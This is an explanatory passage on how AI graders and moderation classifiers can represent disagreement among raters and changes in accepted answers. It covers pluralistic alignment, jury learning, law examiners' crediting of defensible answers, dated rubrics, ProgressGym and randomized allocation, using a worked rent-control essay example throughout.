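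An institution could find out which kinds of mistake its reviewers catch by slipping cases with known answers into their ordinary work, as exam boards do to check their examiners. Some of these cases should be correct rejections, and others should be mistaken ones, with causes such as a lost page, a misread paragraph, or an answer that became correct after the marking scheme was written. If reviewers caught nine in ten of the lost pages but hardly any of the newly correct answers, the institution would know that its appeals could not keep the standard up to date. It would then need someone to receive complaints about the standard itself, with the power to change it and re-mark everyone it had affected.

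## How graders can represent disagreement and change

Fewer people would need to appeal against a standard if graders could show when informed people disagree about an answer or when the accepted answer has changed. A grader that gives each essay only a single number cannot do either.

Suppose a student writes an essay in favour of rent control, and a school has twelve simulated graders score it from 1 to 6. Each is a language model instructed to mark as a different teacher would. Five give the essay 2, two give it 3 and five give it 5. The mean is 3.4 and the median is 3, which only two graders chose. A student who gets a 3 will think the essay is mediocre, although five graders rated it good and five rated it poor.

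The school could report how the graders split, which would be useful feedback on a draft but awkward in an exam, where each essay needs a single grade. It could also have the graders mark the argument separately from the conclusion, by asking whether the essay answers the best objection to rent control and whether its evidence supports its claims. If the twelve graders then mostly agree, their original disagreement was about the policy, and the school can use the marks for the argument. If they still disagree, the school can send the essay to a person, along with the scores and the point in dispute.

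The school should first check that the split isn't random. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), AI judges rated each response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's own most common one. If each simulated grader marks the essay three times and those who gave it a 2 do so every time, the split probably isn't random.

Even a stable split may not match what real teachers think. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) treats each rater's list of scores as an arrow, so the arrows of raters who agree point the same way. The AI judges agreed with one another more than with people. Their arrows were 9 to 11 degrees further from those of the human raters than another human's was, and they used a narrower range of scores. Agreement among twelve simulated graders is therefore weaker evidence of a consensus than agreement among twelve teachers.

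### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can represent a range of views.

An *Overton pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if somebody can conclusively verify it or the overwhelming majority of people accept it. It is merely reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. A grader of this kind would accept an essay on either side of the dispute over the atomic bombings.

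The second half of that definition risks false balance. A sizeable minority of Americans reject human evolution, but a biology examiner should not give credit for that answer. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, although they note that language models were bad at this. For exams, it seems better to count only the evidence and the views of people who know it. Informed people can also be out of date, as anyone still teaching the 2016 mammogram advice would be, but they can at least correct a written list of acceptable answers.

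A *steerably pluralistic* model adopts a perspective that somebody specifies. For example, a school could ask the model to mark as the school's history department would. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) considers this form the best suited to organisations with different values, but it also found that models can make similarly accurate decisions and still differ greatly in how closely they follow an organisation's reasoning. The school should therefore test the reasons as well as the marks, for example by changing a detail the department says is irrelevant and checking that the mark stays the same. Steering by group membership is riskier because it encourages stereotypes, like the DeepSeek model's assumption about what a Chinese person should think of Taiwan.

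A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a particular population would. If five teachers in twelve would give an essay a 2, the model would give it a 2 five times in twelve. This is useful for simulating a survey, but in grading it would make a student's mark depend on a random draw, so two students who handed in the same essay could get a 2 and a 5. A grader should report the distribution instead of drawing a mark from it.

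Tuning seems to make models worse at matching the spread of answers in a population. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with people's, using a distance that is 0 when the two spreads are identical. Google's Gemma was 0.36 from American respondents before tuning and 0.52 after. For comparison, American and Japanese respondents were 0.26 apart. GPT-3 hardly changed, and all these models are old, but most of the results fit the earlier calculation that tuning can turn a 60–40 split into near-unanimity.

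Developers can work against the entrenchment of past consensus. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reviews systems that generate several perspectives and combine them, and others that learn a separate model of preferences for each user or group. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed a model for each community and another to summarise their outputs.

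### Jury learning

A typical moderation classifier learns from majority votes. If three of five people call a comment acceptable and two call it toxic, the classifier learns to call it acceptable. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) keeps every person's label and makes the platform choose whose labels count.

1. A model learns to predict how each person who labelled the training data would rate a new comment. Like a film recommender, it uses the content, the groups the person belongs to, and the person's own earlier ratings.
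2. The platform describes who should fill the seats on a jury, usually twelve. It might ask for six women and six men, with three Black jurors among them.
3. The system picks people from the data who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them.
4. It repeats this with many juries that fit the same description, 100 in the main test, and takes the median of their averages.

The data contained 107,620 comments, rated from 0 to 4 by 17,280 people. When predicting one person's rating, a standard classifier was wrong by 0.90 points on average. Adding information about the person's groups reduced this error to 0.81, and adding the person's own ratings, which accounted for most of the improvement, reduced it to 0.61. For Black raters, whose ratings the standard classifier predicted least accurately of any racial group reported, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

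Sixteen moderators of online communities then designed juries. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data implied and reversed about 14% of the standard classifier's decisions. The reversals tended to involve comments the original raters had disagreed about.

The method would show how easily a different jury could change the essay's result. If the pass mark is 3.5, the essay narrowly fails. But if the twelve graders are typical of a larger pool, about 45% of other twelve-person juries from that pool would pass it. Gordon and colleagues' system reports this kind of figure. It also searches for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision. Here, replacing one grader who gave 2 with one who gave 5 raises the mean to 3.67, and the essay passes.

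If one seat can decide the result, whoever chooses the jurors can decide it too. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a platform that picks racist jurors will get a racist moderator, and that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that people can object to it. Going back to majority votes would only hide the choice of raters, since the raters behind the standard classifier were 74% White even though nobody had decided they should be. A school could reduce the risk of manipulation by having teachers and outside examiners agree on the jury's composition before any essays arrive.

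Somebody must also decide how to combine the jurors' scores. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules for this:

w = (average of s^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here, s is a juror's score, and α sets how much weight the lowest scores get. For the essay, α = 0 gives the mean, 3.4. As α approaches 1, the result approaches 3.1, and for very large α it approaches the lowest score, 2. A high α makes sense if the scores measure how well a moderation policy treats each juror, because it protects those whom the policy treats worst. In essay marking, a high α would let one hostile grader block a high mark.

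Jury learning can only reweight existing opinions, so if a community reclaims a slur after the data was labelled, the platform still has to ask some of that community's members for new labels.

### Training models to predict disagreement

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 15 teams built systems to predict how people would disagree about irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. The systems predicted the spread of labels in one task and each person's label in the other.

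For scales like the school's, the organisers scored the predicted spread by Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, measured as the share of raters moved times the number of points they move. Lower scores are better. A system that predicted a 3 from all twelve graders would score (5 × 1 + 5 × 2)/12 = 1.25. If a system predicted six 2s and six 5s, matching the actual grades would require moving one grader by 1 point and another by 2, so it would score 3/12 = 0.25. The second system does much better by this measure, although it predicts that no grader will give the median grade of 3.

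All three leading systems first predicted each person's labels and then combined them. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave a language model examples of each person's past labels. The winning system, described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), did the same with as many examples as would fit in the prompt. These examples greatly improved its predictions. Age, gender and other personal details added almost nothing, though they helped some smaller models. A school would therefore probably do better to model its simulated graders on real teachers' past marks than on descriptions such as "a strict teacher in her fifties".

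The systems' accuracy varied by task. For sarcasm, the winner's average error in predicting individual ratings was 16% of the scale, compared with 24% for always guessing the most common rating. For irony, the winner got about 29% of individual labels wrong, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common label. Leonardelli and colleagues note that everyone in the test had appeared in the training data, so the competition did not measure how well the systems predict a new person's ratings. None of the tasks involved marking essays.

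Disagreement among human raters can also make an AI grader look better in testing than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) tested recent models on summaries of computer code and found that, when human raters disagree, AI judges often seem to match or beat them if both are compared with a pooled human label. One reason is that an average is easier to match than one person's rating. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* uses a fairer test, which sets aside one of three human raters and compares both that person and the AI with the other two.

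### How law examiners credit several answers

Law examiners have long had to mark answers that reach different conclusions. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) surveys how they do it and how AI graders compare. In Germany, an examiner may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons. The candidate isn't entitled to full marks, because a weak argument for a defensible result can earn fewer points than a strong one. The examiner also may not penalise the same mistake twice.

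A contract dispute can illustrate Nagl's abstract example. Question A, worth four points, is whether the parties made a valid contract. Question B, worth six, is whether the seller broke it, so B arises only if the answer to A is yes.

- A candidate who defensibly answers that there was no contract has no reason to discuss B and should not lose points for leaving it out.
- A candidate who wrongly answers that there was no contract loses points for A. The examiner judges what follows by the candidate's own answer and decides how much the original mistake should count.
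- A candidate who makes a new mistake while discussing B loses points for that separately.

The examiner still has to choose a total for the first candidate. Marking out of ten limits a sound answer to four points, but marking out of four means a short answer can get full marks for less work. Nagl says the examiner needs a rule that gives candidates who take different paths comparable chances to score. One solution would be to give the other six points to a question that arises only if there is no contract, such as whether the buyer must return the goods.

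AI graders have not been shown to handle alternative paths to an answer or mistakes that follow from earlier ones. Nagl found no study that tested either. In a Thai study, three examiners read an unclear grading rule differently. Of 26 AI judges, 22 gave scores in or near the range that fit the majority's reading, and none reproduced the defensible minority reading. A rubric that listed the minority's path in advance would help, but somebody has to think of that path first. Nagl therefore recommends sending any unforeseen path to the examiner.

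Giving credit for the argument can go too far, because some conclusions should fail an answer however well it is written. In a Polish study, an AI judge had the official criteria and the correct analysis but still gave three model-written legal judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The official committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Examiners can list such errors before marking begins, which also protects against false balance. Essays for and against rent control could then both pass, but not an essay that denied that rent control limits rents.

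An essay may also have more than one defensible mark. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares asking raters for a single choice with asking them for every choice they find reasonable. If the five graders who gave the rent control essay a 2 would also accept a 3, then seven of the twelve find a 3 reasonable, which makes it a better compromise than it first seemed. According to Nagl, AI judges chosen for their agreement with forced single labels performed up to 31% worse.

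### Dated rubrics, current sources and abstention

If every grader on a panel learned the same outdated answer, their disagreements won't reveal it, so the rubric needs to record when its answers were correct. Nagl recommends that examiners finalize the rubric before marking, give each correction a new version number, and re-mark every script marked under the old version. An entry for the mammogram question might look like this:

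| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Accepted answer | Begin at 40, then every two years |
| Source | US Preventive Services Task Force, 2024 |
| Applies to | Questions about current practice |
| Earlier answer | From 50, with earlier screening an individual choice (2016) |
| Next check | Before each sitting of the exam |

The third line keeps a grader from applying the 2024 advice to a question about what a doctor should have said in 2018.

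Adding dates to a rubric doesn't keep it current. An AI system could search for current sources before each exam and propose changes for the examiner to approve. Searching once for everyone is safer than letting the grader search as it marks each script, because separate searches could return different results for two students who gave the same answer. The tests on German law also suggest that giving a grader the right text for the right date works better than leaving it to search. But somebody has to decide which source has authority, and on a contested question the most recent source may add to the argument without settling it.

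A grader can also abstain and leave the marking to a person. If it abstained only when unsure, it would miss many newly correct answers, since a model can be quite confident in an outdated fact. Nagl recommends that graders also flag contradictions, unforeseen solutions and marks near the pass line, however confident they are. A school could have graders flag every answer to a question whose rubric entry has recently changed as well.

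*Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment* (2026) uses a second, much smaller model to find ratings that people would probably dispute. The task was to rate how difficult English sentences are for learners. The small model represents each sentence as a point, and the method flags ratings that fit badly with those of the other sentences. This could catch an odd mark, but if a grader applied an outdated standard to every script, no mark would look odd.

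Abstention can leave much of the marking to people. In one calculus exam that Nagl cites, people had to mark about 70% of the items for the results to be as accurate as human marking. A guaranteed error rate also holds only on average, so the grader may not refer a particular student's unusual answer to a person.

### ProgressGym's attempt to model moral change

A dated rubric follows changes after they happen. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI could anticipate changes in moral opinion. (Tianyi Qiu is also the first author of *The Lock-in Hypothesis*.) The researchers collected texts written between 1221 and 2022 and used them to train two language models for each of nine centuries, starting from Meta's Llama 3. Each century's models stand in for the people of that time. The models' answers to thousands of moral questions place them on 19 dimensions, which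 makes it possible to measure how far apart two centuries are.

In the first of three tests, an AI must keep up as the preferences it learns from change from one century to the next. In the second, it must come close to the values of centuries it has not reached yet. In the third, the simulated people also learn from the AI, so an AI that keeps repeating their present values can hold them back.

The simplest method retunes the AI to each century's preferences. The alternative predicts the next century's preferences by extrapolating from past ones, and tunes the AI to the prediction. If support for an answer, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from −0.2 to 0.2 in one century, linear extrapolation gives 0.6 for the next.

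Extrapolation helped with one standard tuning method, where its best score on the prediction test was 29.5, compared with 23.3 for keeping up. With the other method, extrapolation scored at most 31.3, while keeping up scored 31.7, the highest result on the test. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and acknowledge that their century models reflect historical trends poorly. Almost all the text is in English, and Llama 3 had already learned from modern text before it was trained on thirteenth-century text.

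A better model of history would still have to distinguish progress from other change. Compulsory sterilisation laws were spreading in the 1920s, and an AI that extrapolated from them would have predicted more of them. Marking students by the opinions an AI predicts people will hold in 2050 would also be unfair to students who argue well for current ones. Forecasts would be more useful to an examination board as a warning that a rubric entry may soon need review.

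### Algorithmic pluralism

A grader that represents disagreement well can still exclude the same people everywhere if every institution uses it. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) ask how institutions must differ to prevent this. They build on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, which are decisions people must get past to reach other opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and strictly excludes those who fail, and legitimate if it has a good justification.

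In their example, a single contest at age 16 decides who becomes a warrior, and only warriors live well. A bottleneck like this can be too severe even when it is accurate. Even if every child had the same training and the contest perfectly measured fighting ability, people with other talents would have no way to succeed.

Jain and colleagues distinguish five things that could vary: the parts of the algorithms, the criteria, the decision processes, the decision-makers, and the people who get opportunities. They argue that only variation in the last is necessary. They imagine a society in which a single decision-maker uses one algorithm and one criterion to give 99% of people a good life. The algorithm excludes a different 1% each year, so nobody stays excluded.

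By this measure, buying from different suppliers is not enough to ensure diversity, since the ten companies' models all picked older applicants less often. Jain and colleagues want regulators to collect hiring outcomes from many employers, because no single firm can see whom its competitors reject. This could show, for example, that people with career gaps are being rejected everywhere.

Some severe bottlenecks are worth keeping, however. Most patients would not want surgeons held to different standards, even if the licensing exam ends some careers. Pluralism could still mean letting candidates retake the exam or show the same competence in another way. There is much less reason to insist on one standard for ordinary office jobs, where employers disagree about what makes a good worker.

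### Partial lotteries

A single algorithm can give more people a chance if it includes some randomness. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) offer two arguments for this in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. The first comes from the philosopher John Broome. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, fairness requires giving each an equal chance. It would then be odd to give no chance to a patient whose claim was only very slightly weaker. Broome therefore favours a lottery in which every claim gets some chance and stronger claims get better odds.

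In the simplest version, a person's chance of being picked first is

that person's claim ÷ the sum of everyone's claims.

If three candidates have claims of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to one place, their chances of getting it are 50%, 30% and 20%. The strongest candidate loses half the time, which few employers would accept.

The second argument is that scores are uncertain. A screener may have no basis for ranking one applicant 100th and another 101st, so treating the cutoff as exact is misleading. This supports a more modest lottery, limited to applicants whose scores are too close to rank reliably. For example, an employer with 100 interviews to offer could give 80 to the highest-scoring applicants and fill the other 20 by lottery from the next 60, who would each have a one-in-three chance.

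| Rank by score | Chance of an interview by score alone | Chance with the partial lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 80 | Certain | Certain |
| 81 to 100 | Certain | 1 in 3 |
| 101 to 140 | None | 1 in 3 |
| Below 140 | None | None |

This doesn't fully satisfy Broome, because everyone in the draw has the same chance and those ranked below 140th have none. But it loses far fewer suitable people than a full lottery. Suppose that half of the applicants ranked 81 to 100 are suitable, and 45% of those ranked 101 to 140. In the last 20 interviews, the employer would find 10 suitable people by score alone and 9.3 on average with the lottery. If only 20% of the lower group were suitable, the lottery average would fall to 6, and the employer should draw from a smaller group. The right size depends on how well the score predicts performance near the cutoff, which many employers have never measured.

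The benefit is larger when many employers share a screener. An applicant whom it ranks 120th at ten such employers would get no interviews by score alone, but would have a 98% chance of at least one with ten separate lotteries. Each employer must run its own draw, because if the vendor drew once for all of them, the same people would again lose everywhere. The total number of interviews stays the same, so an applicant ranked 90th at all ten would drop from ten interviews to about three.

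Hedden and Raghavan object to lotteries because applicants differ in merit. This objection counts against Broome's argument but has less force against the argument from uncertainty, which applies only when employers can't tell from the score which applicants have more merit. The argument from uncertainty also gets stronger as more employers rely on the same doubtful score.

When there are too few interviews for equally good applicants, some will miss out however they are chosen, and a lottery at least gives them all the same chance. Exam marks are not scarce, so the student who wrote about rent control should get a considered mark, even if a person has to decide it.

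The lottery would also give an employer a version of the random group that Bana wanted to let past the screen. If the applicants drawn from ranks 101 to 140 interview as well as those from ranks 81 to 100, the score isn't useful at that point in the list. If those from the lower ranks regularly do better, the employer may need to replace the screener.
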